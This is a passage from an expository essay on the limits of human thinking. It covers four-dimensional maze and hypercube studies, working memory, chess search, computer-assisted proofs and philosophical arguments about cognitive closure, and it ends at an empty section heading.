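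The stretches in the real mazes varied from three to six blocks. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player with perfect three-dimensional skill who always ignored the first stretch. The simulated player's average error was 28°, and it rose to 38° when they made the player as inaccurate in three dimensions as one of their human players. They credited a person with four-dimensional skill only if the person's error was clearly below 28°.

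Subject 1's error averaged 97° over the first ten mazes, which was no better than guessing. It fell quickly over the first 20 mazes and then stayed near 46° for the next 120, which was worse than either simulated player's error. After about 140 mazes, it began to fall again, and it averaged less than 16° over the last ten. The table shows the average errors of all five players.

| Subject | 4D mazes played | Hours in 4D mazes | First ten 4D mazes | Last ten 4D mazes | Last ten 3D mazes |
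|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 5.4 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 3.2 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 1.6 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 4.0 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 3.6 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five beat the 28° benchmark, and Subjects 1 and 3 became about as accurate in four dimensions as in three after less than six hours of play. Subject 5 stopped improving at almost exactly the level of a perfect three-dimensional player who ignores one stretch. Aflalo and Graziano could not tell whether this person needed more practice or would never have learned. Subject 1 was also stuck for 120 mazes before improving, so more practice might well have helped Subject 5.

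Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain plots routes using general rules for distances and turns, rather than a built-in map of three-dimensional space. They think it can learn to apply these rules to other kinds of space.

Earlier work at the University of California, Irvine had less encouraging results. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, a web page about the project, describes a four-dimensional building with 18 rooms. Players had to find a yellow box and hurry back to the starting room, and their times improved quickly. But they could do this by remembering landmarks, without understanding how the rooms were arranged in four dimensions. In other mazes, players had to estimate the direction and distance of the starting room. Everyone got better at this, but only two players showed they could account for every kind of four-dimensional turn.

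### Could arithmetic have been enough?

Wang objected that players could have solved Aflalo and Graziano's task by algebra, without picturing a four-dimensional space. A player might keep a list of how far away the start is in each direction. After walking three blocks, the player records "3 behind". A left turn changes this to "3 left", because whatever was behind the player is now on their left. After five more blocks, the list is "3 left, 5 behind", and an upward turn changes it to "3 left, 5 above". Hot and cold turns need rules of the same kind. At the end, the player has four numbers that give the direction of the start, and has to turn the crosshairs roughly that way.

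The simulations don't rule out this objection. They show how well someone could do by ignoring a dimension, but a player keeping a list of numbers wouldn't ignore any dimension. The learning curves don't settle the question either. Subject 3 improved abruptly at around the thirtieth maze, which could have come from a sudden insight into the space or the discovery of a useful rule. Aflalo and Graziano say they do not know what strategies people used. It would help to ask the players, or to make them count backwards while they play, which should disrupt a list of numbers more than a sense of direction.

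Whether players relied on rules may not matter much to the question of generality, since a player who did still learned, within a few hours, to do something that no ancestor had done. But the objection does leave it unclear whether people's spatial sense adapted to a new kind of space or a more general kind of reasoning took over.

### Distances and hypervolumes

In 2009, Ambinder, Wang and colleagues tested four adults without giving feedback, so that they could not discover tricks by watching their scores. The adults saw random four-dimensional tetrahedra, which have five corners, pass through ordinary space one slice at a time. A ball passing through the flat bug's plane in this way would look to the bug like a circle that grew and then shrank.

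The participants judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface. According to Ogmen and colleagues, the true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. The participants were not guessing, though their answers were often far from exact. Wang (2009), in *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality*, found that one experienced observer could learn to judge such distances by watching the shapes move, without controlling them.

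Wang later thought that people could pass these tests too easily without reasoning in four dimensions, since a length has only one dimension and an angle lies in a plane. In 2014 she asked three adults to estimate *hypervolume*, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. A box with edges of 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a hypervolume of 120, the product of all four. The participants watched objects rotate and got no feedback. Their estimates tended to rise with the true hypervolume, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73.

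Andrew Frank published a commentary disputing Wang's conclusion, and she replied that people's estimates of hypervolume were stronger evidence than the earlier tests had provided. They disagreed about whether anyone needs a four-dimensional representation to estimate hypervolume. This is hard to settle because people could use a shortcut. If the four edges of a set of boxes vary independently and by similar proportions, someone who multiplied three edges and ignored the fourth would give answers that correlated at about 0.87 with the true hypervolumes, on a logarithmic scale. A correlation is good evidence of a four-dimensional representation only if the researcher has ruled out such shortcuts.

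Part of the dispute is about how well people must perform to show that they have a four-dimensional representation. Wang and Street (2013), in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, argue that better-than-chance performance on a new spatial task is enough, however inaccurate it is. This seems too lenient, because Aflalo and Graziano's simulated player would meet that standard even though it ignores one dimension.

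### Handling hypercubes

In a 2018 study that Ogmen and colleagues describe, Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto gave people up to three hours to explore a hypercube from different viewpoints. Each of its eight sides had a different colour. Participants then had to travel between checkpoints in the four-dimensional space. Of the 12 participants, eight reached at least 70% of the checkpoints correctly, three did poorly and one dropped out.

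In another test, participants saw several views of a coloured hypercube and had to say, for example, which colour was opposite green. Seven of 12 did well, three did poorly and two dropped out. The seven who did well may not have pictured the hypercube. Opposite sides of a hypercube, like those of a solid cube, can't be seen at the same time from outside, so participants could have eliminated every colour that appeared alongside green.

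The largest hands-on study is *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021). Seventy people, 22 of them with a background in mathematics or physics, wore virtual-reality headsets and used a controller in each hand to rotate a wire-frame hypercube. They had eight minutes to turn it to match a series of eight targets, then ten minutes to play with it freely, and then tried the same targets again.

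The typical participant matched three of the eight targets both times. The experts improved from an average of 3.1 to 3.8, while everyone else stayed at about 2.9. Participants also got better at telling real hypercubes from impossible ones. Of the shapes they accepted as real, 58% were real before the free play and 67% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. But everyone took the same tests twice, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to them.

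The experts had no clear lead at the start. Knowing the mathematics of four dimensions apparently did not let them see how to turn a hypercube, though it may have helped them learn from handling one. Even after practice, some participants worked by trial and error. One described slowly trying several axes to see which worked.

Two newer studies suggest that results depend heavily on the details of the test. Akdoğan, Alaçam and Yağmur-Kilimci (2025, *Exploring the influence of architectural education on higher-dimensional spatial abilities*) gave 101 students in Türkiye an online test with ten questions, six of them about hypercubes. Each question showed a shape and asked which of two drawings could be the same shape after a rotation. Architecture students were more accurate than the others. This may reflect their training, or spatially gifted students may be more likely to choose architecture.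 The researchers made the wrong answers by distorting the hypercube, so students could also have answered correctly by picking the more symmetrical drawing, without thinking about a fourth dimension.

*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, describes only a pilot experiment. Participants looked at flat images of four-dimensional objects built from several hypercubes and judged whether two objects were the same or mirror images. With new objects, they did little better than chance without feedback, but reliably better with it. When the same object appeared throughout, they got almost everything right, even without feedback. They may have memorised what that object looked like from various angles rather than learned its four-dimensional structure.

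### Does it bend?

The shadow of a turning wire cube changes shape, although the cube doesn't. People who watch such a shadow often see a rigid cube turning, because their brains reconstruct the missing dimension. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could do something similar with a hypercube.

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the three-dimensional "shadows" of two hypercubes, one above the other. Both turned, but one also changed shape. Participants had three seconds to choose the rigid one, and they did the same task with ordinary cubes. Six people took part, including one of the researchers. One scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and He and colleagues left that person out of the analysis. The other five got these results:

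| Direction of the distortion | Headset | Correct with cubes | Correct with hypercubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right | Fixed | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| In–out | Fixed | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Up–down | Fixed | 61.8% | 71.8% |
| In–out | Free to move | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Up–down | Free to move | 96.6% | 92.3% |

He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cubes and hypercubes, but with five participants they could easily have missed a real difference. When participants could move their heads, they were significantly slower with hypercubes.

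The distortions also ran along the three ordinary directions, so participants may have noticed the stretching in the shadow without working out anything about the hypercube. He and colleagues argue against this, because making the shapes more irregular did not affect performance. But they acknowledge that people may have used visual skills they already had, since nobody's accuracy improved much from one session to the next. They call the ability "3½D perception" because they found no evidence that anyone had a full visual experience of four dimensions.

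### Balls in eight dimensions

Mathematicians routinely work in spaces with far more than four dimensions. They rarely need to picture these spaces, because the symbols work the same way however many dimensions there are. A corner of a cube, for instance, can be written as a list of three zeros or ones, such as (0, 1, 1). A corner of an eight-dimensional cube is a list of eight, so anyone who can multiply can work out that the cube has 2⁸, or 256, corners.

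Calculation also gives answers that people would never reach by imagining. Draw a square with sides of 4 and put a circle of radius 1 in each corner, so that neighbouring circles touch. There is room in the middle for a small circle that touches all four. The centre of each corner circle is √2 from the middle of the square, so the small circle has a radius of √2 − 1, or 0.41. In *n* dimensions, with balls in a box, the same reasoning gives a radius of √*n* − 1:

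| Dimensions | Radius of the middle ball | Compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | Smaller than the corner balls |
| 4 | 1 | The same size as the corner balls |
| 9 | 2 | Touches the sides of the box |
| 10 | 2.16 | Sticks out of the box |

People can accept that a ball surrounded by other balls inside a box could stick out of the box, even though this seems absurd and they can't picture it, because each step of the calculation is easy to check.

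Research mathematicians use the same approach on a larger scale. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal balls fills eight-dimensional space most densely. In that arrangement, each ball touches 240 others. Her proof builds on a method by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, and depends on finding a function with special properties. The function's only input is the distance between two points, which is a single number in any space. She and four colleagues soon solved the problem in 24 dimensions too.

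At the time, nobody had solved the problem in four dimensions. Eight dimensions are surely harder to picture than four, but they can be easier for a mathematician working with symbols, because eight-dimensional space allows an exceptionally symmetrical arrangement.

### Would more practice be enough?

The difficulty of navigating in four dimensions is at least partly a resource limit. Most of Aflalo and Graziano's players overcame it with a few hours of practice, whether they used a spatial sense or a list of numbers. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from having more to keep track of, since a hypercube has twice as many corners as a cube and twice as many planes to rotate in.

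In the studies that counted failures, between about a sixth and two-fifths of participants dropped out or did poorly. The groups were small and often made up of students, and volunteers are probably better at this kind of task than most people, so nobody knows what share of the population could learn it.

The inability to see in four dimensions looks more like a structural limit. Some mathematicians say they can do it, but such reports are hard to check, and none of the experiments established that a participant had a full visual experience of a four-dimensional object. Success at other tasks is not good evidence of such an experience, because people could often have used rules, symmetry or familiar three-dimensional cues. If the limit is structural, mathematics lets people reason about a hypercube without making it look solid to them, just as a prism separates two identical-looking yellows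 without making them look different to the naked eye.

The case for a structural limit is incomplete, because nobody has practised for long enough. Babies spend months looking at, reaching for and crawling around three-dimensional things, while Subject 1 spent about five and a half hours in four-dimensional mazes. Ogmen and colleagues also raise the possibility that people could learn to see in four dimensions only in early childhood. Hundreds of hours of training would be a fairer test for adults, especially with images in which three-dimensional cues didn't help. Ogmen and colleagues suggest adapting random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that reveal a shape only when the brain combines them to see depth.

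A computer program needs no such training. The maze software tracked four dimensions with the same equations it used for three, plus an extra number for each position. Human spatial ability is evidently specialized for three dimensions in a way that a program's need not be, but people have still learned to find their way in four and proved theorems about 24.

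## What else limits human thinking, and which limits do tools remove?

Few people need to picture a fourth spatial dimension, but everyone runs into limits on memory, learning and planning. Someone who hears a long phone number forgets the last few digits, and a chess player who looks several moves ahead loses track of the pieces. Pencils and computers get round some of these limits so well that people easily overlook the limits.

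### How much fits in the mind at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can briefly remember about seven *chunks*, which are groups of items that a person treats as one. Few people could repeat twelve random digits. But *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is only four chunks for someone who already knows the groups.

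In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued from a wide range of experiments that the real limit is three to five chunks. People often seem to hold more because they silently repeat the items. When Chen and Cowan prevented this repetition in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, participants recalled about three chunks however long the list was. Read and colleagues' figure of seven items for human adults may therefore be too high, which would make people's lead over chimpanzees in working memory smaller than it looked.

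The limit also varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits or nearly six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. They often forget how items are connected before they forget the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on lists of words. When they made a mistake, they usually gave another word from the same list, so they remembered which words they had seen but not where each one belonged.

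Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that reasoning is limited by how many relationships a person has to keep in mind at once, and that this limit is related to the limit on memory.

Graeme Halford had already looked for this limit using bar charts. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 7 out of ten and frozen chocolate cake 5, a difference of 2. They rate fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 3, a difference of 5. Their preference for fresh cake is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate. This is a *two-way interaction*, because the effect of one variable (freshness) depends on another (flavour). In a three-way interaction, that 3-point gap would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes had icing. In a four-way interaction, icing's effect on that gap would depend on a fourth variable.

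Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave problems like this to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such charts. Participants had to choose the wording that correctly completed a description of each chart. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Some said that "everything fell apart" at four variables and they had to go back. The researchers compared each four-variable problem with a pair of three-variable problems that involved a similar amount of reading, so the extra difficulty probably came from having to combine everything at once.

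Problems with four items are not always hard. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, asked 220 students to put letters in order from clues such as "B is less than G", without making notes. The students averaged 9.7 out of 10 with three letters and 9.5 with four. A person can solve these puzzles by placing one letter at a time, whereas Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard to split up.

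This difference matters because Halford drew a strong conclusion from the bar charts. In a 2005 University of Queensland news release, *How much information is too much information?*, he said that people would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. But people have learned to navigate four-dimensional mazes and proved theorems about 24 dimensions. They could do this because most problems, including hard ones, can be broken into steps that each involve only a few relationships.

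### Learning a game without the usual clues

People learn many new tasks quickly because they already know a lot about how the world works. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

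| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and monsters | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Dangerous things look attractive, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two ladders or platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
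| Decoy blocks hide which blocks matter | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these clues are missing | About 20 minutes | About 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may understate how hard that version was. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

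To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The check is useful but not conclusive, because the researchers averaged only five successful runs per version, and a cluttered screen might confuse a person without affecting a program.

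The program had so little knowledge that it needed about four million actions to finish the smaller game, whether or not the objects looked familiar. People needed about 3,000 with familiar objects and 6,500 without them.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people all assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This is a small-scale example of the no-free-lunch theorem, because the assumption lowered people's scores here even though it saves time in most games.

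Some of these expectations are learned, such as what a key is for. But babies of two months already expect an object to move as a connected whole, and Dubey and colleagues point out that players were hurt most by losing the expectations that develop earliest. Because the experiment used adults, it cannot show how much of the advantage came from evolution and how much from experience. It suggests that unfamiliar problems slow people down rather than stop them, because people finished even the hardest version.

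### Walking and calculus

Yudkowsky observes that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much simpler. He seems to mean that a machine needs less to do calculus than to walk. The rules for finding the slope of a curve fit on one page. In 1961, James Slagle's program SAINT could solve most of the harder calculus problems from first-year exams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To walk, a machine has to balance a heavy, jointed body, react to every bump and correct each step before it falls. More than 50 years after SAINT, several robots in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA fell over while trying to open doors or climb out of a car.

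Tasks that people find easy have often been hard for machines, and vice versa. Researchers call this pattern *Moravec's paradox*, after Hans Moravec. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve movement and vision, which feel effortless because people are unaware of the enormous amount of processing behind them. Calculus is only about 350 years old, so people learn it with brains that evolved for other things.

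Even skills that people learn easily take practice. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues found that toddlers at play took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour. A student who did calculus exercises at that rate would probably improve quickly. But nobody learns calculus without lessons, the way nearly every healthy child learns to walk.

The paradox shows that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is in general. Goldfeder and colleagues take it as evidence that human generality is an illusion, but it compares how easily people learn different things. The claim that people are general is about how many things they can learn, including hard ones such as calculus, which millions of people have learned.

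### Why chess programs see further

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and each allows about 35 replies. Looking two turns ahead therefore means considering 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play. The table shows how fast the number grows. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second.

| Turns ahead, counting both players | Lines of play | Time at one a second | Time at 200 million a second |
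|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 20 minutes | Almost none |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 17 days | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 58 years | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71,000 years | 3 hours |

Good programs skip most of these lines. If one reply to a move wins the queen for nothing, the program can usually reject the move without checking the other 34 replies. In the best case, this reduces the 1.8 billion lines for six turns to about 86,000, which would still take a person about 24 hours to check at one a second.

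A chess program can search the tree of moves without holding all of it in memory. It can follow one line to the end, note the score, take back the last move and try the next. It needs to store little more than the current line and the best scores so far, though real programs also save positions to avoid repeating work. A person could follow the same procedure in principle, but would have to picture the board correctly each time a move is made or taken back. One misplaced bishop can spoil everything that follows. People are at a disadvantage mainly because they are slow and make mistakes, and both are resource limits.

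Strong chess players compensate for mental limits by recognising patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a position from a real game for five seconds. A master put about 16 pieces back in the right places, compared with four for a beginner. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's advantage came from knowing thousands of common arrangements, each remembered as a single chunk.

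Machines can also play chess well by relying more on judgement and less on search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and made up the difference by judging positions better. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that reached grandmaster strength in fast online games without looking ahead. It had learned from about 15 billion evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. No person could study that many examples, so people would still be at a disadvantage in a game that depended only on judgement.

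### Three limits behind the rest

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that many features of human intelligence are responses to three limits: people have little time to learn, one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know into someone else's head.

The first limit is severe, since even a very long life contains less than a million hours. Reading aloud the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take over 5,000 years without a break. People cannot get more data by spending more money, so they need good expectations about the world to learn from the little they have. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied some of these expectations, a little like the training an AI system receives before anyone gives it a particular task.

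The second limit explains why people break problems into parts. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but people need a computer to find such a short solution. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and instructions that fit in a booklet. Griffiths concludes that intelligence does not require intermediate goals, since a mind with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end. Go experts found some moves by AI programs alien because they could not tell what the moves were for.

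People also have to decide how much thinking a problem deserves. Griffiths uses a theory called *rational metareasoning*, in which the best amount of thinking is the amount that gives the highest value after subtracting its cost:

Value of thinking = expected result of the action it leads to − cost of the thinking

Suppose a chess player has found a move that gives a 60% chance of winning. Ten more minutes of thought would turn up a move that gives 65%, but having less time later in the game would lower that chance by 8 points, to 57%. The player should therefore move now. On this view, some human errors are worth accepting to save effort.

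The third limit is that people can't pass on their experience directly, as machines can by copying a file. A person who has learned to recognise tigers can only teach others by describing them, drawing them or pointing to one. This is one reason people have language, teaching and writing.

Griffiths's account fits the evidence on memory, games and chess, and the limits help explain what a good solution would look like, but why people found so much of it remains largely unexplained. As he acknowledges, all vertebrates have these limits. Chimpanzees also have short lives and single brains, but they did not develop calculus or scientific journals. The account is also easier to apply to known facts than to test. One test would be to give machines the same limits and see whether they develop teaching and intermediate goals without copying them from people.

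### What tools change

Writing mainly helps with memory. On paper, anyone can calculate the size of the interaction in the five-way bar charts that Halford and colleagues' participants could not interpret. Five variables with two values each give 32 bars. Subtracting the bars in pairs leaves 16 differences, and repeating this leaves eight, then four, two and one. These 31 subtractions give the exact size of the interaction. But someone who has done them may still be unable to explain what the result means for cakes, because that requires thinking about all five variables together.

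Good notation can make a relationship easier to grasp by letting people see it at a glance. As *Flexibility in data interpretation* explains, a reader can see the difference between two bars as a single gap, without working out either value. A table of the same numbers doesn't allow this. However, *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* notes that people often misread graphs.

Compressing an idea also hides its parts. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A speedometer reduces this relationship between three things to one position on a dial, which is all a driver needs to obey a speed limit. But to work out how a change in distance or time would affect the speed, the driver cannot use the dial alone and has to go back to the full formula.

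Division of labour lets a group do work that requires more learning than one person could fit into a lifetime. In 2015 two teams of physicists published a joint paper, with more than 5,000 authors, estimating the mass of a subatomic particle called the Higgs boson. No one person could have learned to build every part of the detectors and analyse all the data. But people who work together have to communicate, and they can only communicate so much. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Large teams cope by splitting into groups that share only their results, so most members have to trust work they could not check.

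Computers help most with search and calculation. A program also need not share human expectations, so it can reduce the harm they do, as the random program did in the princess game. Tools do much less to change what comes naturally to people. A student with a calculator still finds it easier to recognise a face than to understand an integral.

### A proof too long to read

One mathematical problem shows how much a person understands as tools get stronger. A *Pythagorean triple* is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third (9 + 16 = 25). The problem is whether someone can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

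For the numbers up to 10, a person can do this mentally, because there are only two triples, (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10), and making 5 and 10 red and the rest blue is enough. Up to 20 there are six triples, and most people would want a pencil. Making 5, 10, 12 and 17 red and the rest blue works. Up to 100 there are 52 triples, but someone with paper and patience could still find a colouring and check it against the list. At this stage the person understands everything, including why the answer is right.

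In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to find a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824. Nobody could keep it in mind, but checking any one triple is as easy as before. They also proved that no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825. This was much harder, because it meant ruling out 2^7,825 possibilities, a number with 2,356 digits. They reduced these to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes. At 25 characters a second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read it.

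Mathematicians still know what the theorem means, why the reduction to a trillion cases is valid, and why each kind of step in the proof is sound. They can also write a short program to check the steps, and other researchers later used a checker that they had proved correct. But nobody knows why colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 and not at some other number. A shorter proof may yet provide a reason. There may also be no such reason, in which case even a far more powerful mind would have to go through the cases.

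## Could some problems be easy for other minds and incomprehensible to us?

Rats can learn complicated mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky describes one that he thinks no rat could learn. The rat has to turn right at every junction whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at all the others. People find the rule simple, and a computer can follow it with a few lines of code. Chomsky argues that more training would not help the rat, because it cannot form the concept of a prime number.

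Several philosophers have drawn an analogy with people:

1. Every other animal seems to have truths that it cannot grasp.
2. Humans are animals too, and their brains evolved to help them survive and reproduce, not to understand the universe.
3. So there are probably truths that humans cannot grasp either.

A truth that is incomprehensible to humans would remain so however much time they had, although another sort of mind might find it easy. The computer proof about coloured numbers is not an example, because only its length prevents people from understanding it.

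### What the rat fails to learn

Chomsky uses the maze as an illustration, and a real experiment would have to rule out shortcuts. Rats have some sense of order. In 1986, Davis and Bradford taught rats to enter the third, fourth or fifth tunnel in a row of six. A rat could also memorise the turns in a short maze. In a maze with 30 junctions, a rat that turned right at odd numbers and left at even ones would be correct at 23 junctions (77%) without knowing what a prime is. To show that it had learned the rule, a rat would have to do better than these shortcuts allow in mazes it had never seen.

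People could fail this test too. Someone who didn't know the rule might walk the maze for years without thinking of primes, and a person who grew up without number words would be even less likely to think of them. But a teacher could probably explain counting to that person, then division, then primes. Failure alone is therefore weak evidence that a mind cannot form a concept, though failure after years of good teaching is much stronger evidence.

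The philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the best-known version of the argument, blurs the difference between not knowing something and being unable to learn it. McGinn thinks it would be dogmatic to claim that people can know everything at this stage of their evolution, and he invites readers to imagine the same claim about Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Ice Age Europe. But Cro-Magnon brains were at least as large as ours, and a Cro-Magnon baby raised today could presumably learn physics. Their ignorance of electrons was probably not due to a limit in their brains.

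### Problems, mysteries and closure

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which human minds can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. He thinks people are born with a capacity to form scientific theories, which makes some theories easy to think of and puts others out of reach. Without such a capacity, nobody could choose among the endless theories that fit the evidence. People make scientific progress where the theories they can form happen to include a true one. Chomsky considers this partly luck, since evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to do physics.

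Jerry Fodor, who developed the idea of mental modules, argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that practically any theory of the mind, with or without modules, implies that minds are *epistemically bounded*. This means that a mind's own structure prevents it from reaching some truths. Fodor reasoned that anything that can learn, unlike a brick, must have some mental structure, and that this structure will limit what it can believe.

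The last step of Fodor's argument is less secure than it looks, because a mind's structure can favour some beliefs without excluding any. The ideal agent AIXI, for instance, favours simple environments without ruling out any computable one. Real minds probably exclude some ideas, but the argument does not show that human minds exclude any important ones.

McGinn uses the term *cognitive closure* for a mind's inability to understand a theory using the ways it has of forming concepts. He adds that something can be real even if a mind is closed to it. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot conceive of them, just as ultraviolet light is real even though people cannot see it.

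McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, just as some natural process explains how life arose from lifeless matter. People could look for this property by examining their own experience or by studying the brain. Examining experience reveals what pain is like, but not how it depends on nerve cells. Studying the brain reveals cells and electrical currents, and he thinks explaining these will only require more concepts of the same physical kind. If neither method can lead to the property, people will never find it.

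McGinn also uses the example of bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces its experiences. He thinks that nobody could understand such a theory without knowing what those experiences are like, and that no human can know this. This requirement seems too demanding, since a colour-blind scientist can understand how the eye and brain distinguish red from green without having seen the difference.

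McGinn admits that centuries of failure are "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". People who confidently predicted that something would never be known have often been wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had worked out how to identify chemical elements, including some in the Sun, from the light they give off.

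### Can people ask a question whose answer they cannot grasp?

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with monkeys. He argued that monkeys cannot understand questions about electrons, whereas people can understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. He thought language makes this difference, since it lets people form an unlimited range of questions and ideas.

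But a mind that can ask a question may not be able to understand the answer. McGinn points out that children often understand a question before they can follow its solution. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might wonder why water freezes, but it could never think of atoms. Neither example proves that some answers are permanently beyond humans, because children can come to understand the solution as they grow up and the other mind is imaginary.

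Mathematics provides a firmer example, because people can state short theorems whose shortest proofs would not fit in all the world's libraries. If a formula could compute, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic. So any limit computed this way, however fast it grows with the length of the theorem, is too small for some theorems.

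That is still not cognitive closure, because any other finite mind using the same axioms would face the same proofs. A limit counts as closure only if it comes from the particular mind, holds in principle, and rules out a true theory completely. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) insist on the first of these conditions in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. For example, nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but aliens in our position couldn't either, so that limit doesn't come from the human mind.

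Dennett also argued that if a good explanation of consciousness would fit in a short book of simple English sentences, people could read that book, since they can make sense of any grammatical sentence. But people can often parse a sentence without understanding it. Most readers can tell that "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" is grammatical but have no idea what it means.

However, those readers can look up "compact", then the words in its definition, and so on until they reach words they know. People can in principle work their way up to any explanation that can be built from familiar ideas in this way. This is a strong reply to the analogy with rats, because nobody can give a rat a definition. Two kinds of explanation could still be beyond people. One would need a concept that no chain of definitions could convey, as no definition can convey the look of red to someone born blind.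 The other would use only definable concepts but require someone to consider too many things at once.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that anyone who can create explanations can understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks this ability does not come in degrees, and that people have it while rats do not. He therefore rejects the idea that another kind of mind could be as far beyond us in understanding as we are beyond rats.

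Deutsch asks what could allow another mind to understand an explanation that people can't. If people lack speed or memory, they can use computers to make up for it, as they already use pencil and paper. If the claim is that they lack something else, Deutsch thinks it amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation. He compares this to believing in the supernatural, because someone could use it to protect any idea from criticism.

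The first half of this reply relies on people's ability to run any program, but running a program doesn't guarantee understanding it. The second half overlooks that something can be beyond a mind's understanding without being supernatural. Monkeys can't understand electrons, but physicists can explain them. Something could be beyond humans in the same way unless people have crossed a threshold that monkeys have not, and the two sides disagree about whether they have.

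Some evidence supports Deutsch's view. People have learned about curved space, infinite sets of different sizes and particles with no definite position, even though none of these was any use to their ancestors. Nobody has produced an explanation that another mind understands but people have failed to learn after serious teaching. Until recently, though, no other mind could have offered one, so the lack of an example was only weak evidence.

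His claim is also hard to test. Deutsch can say that anything people fail to understand hasn't been explained well enough yet, while Chomsky can say that whatever they do understand was a problem all along and that the mysteries lie elsewhere.

### Having a theory without grasping it

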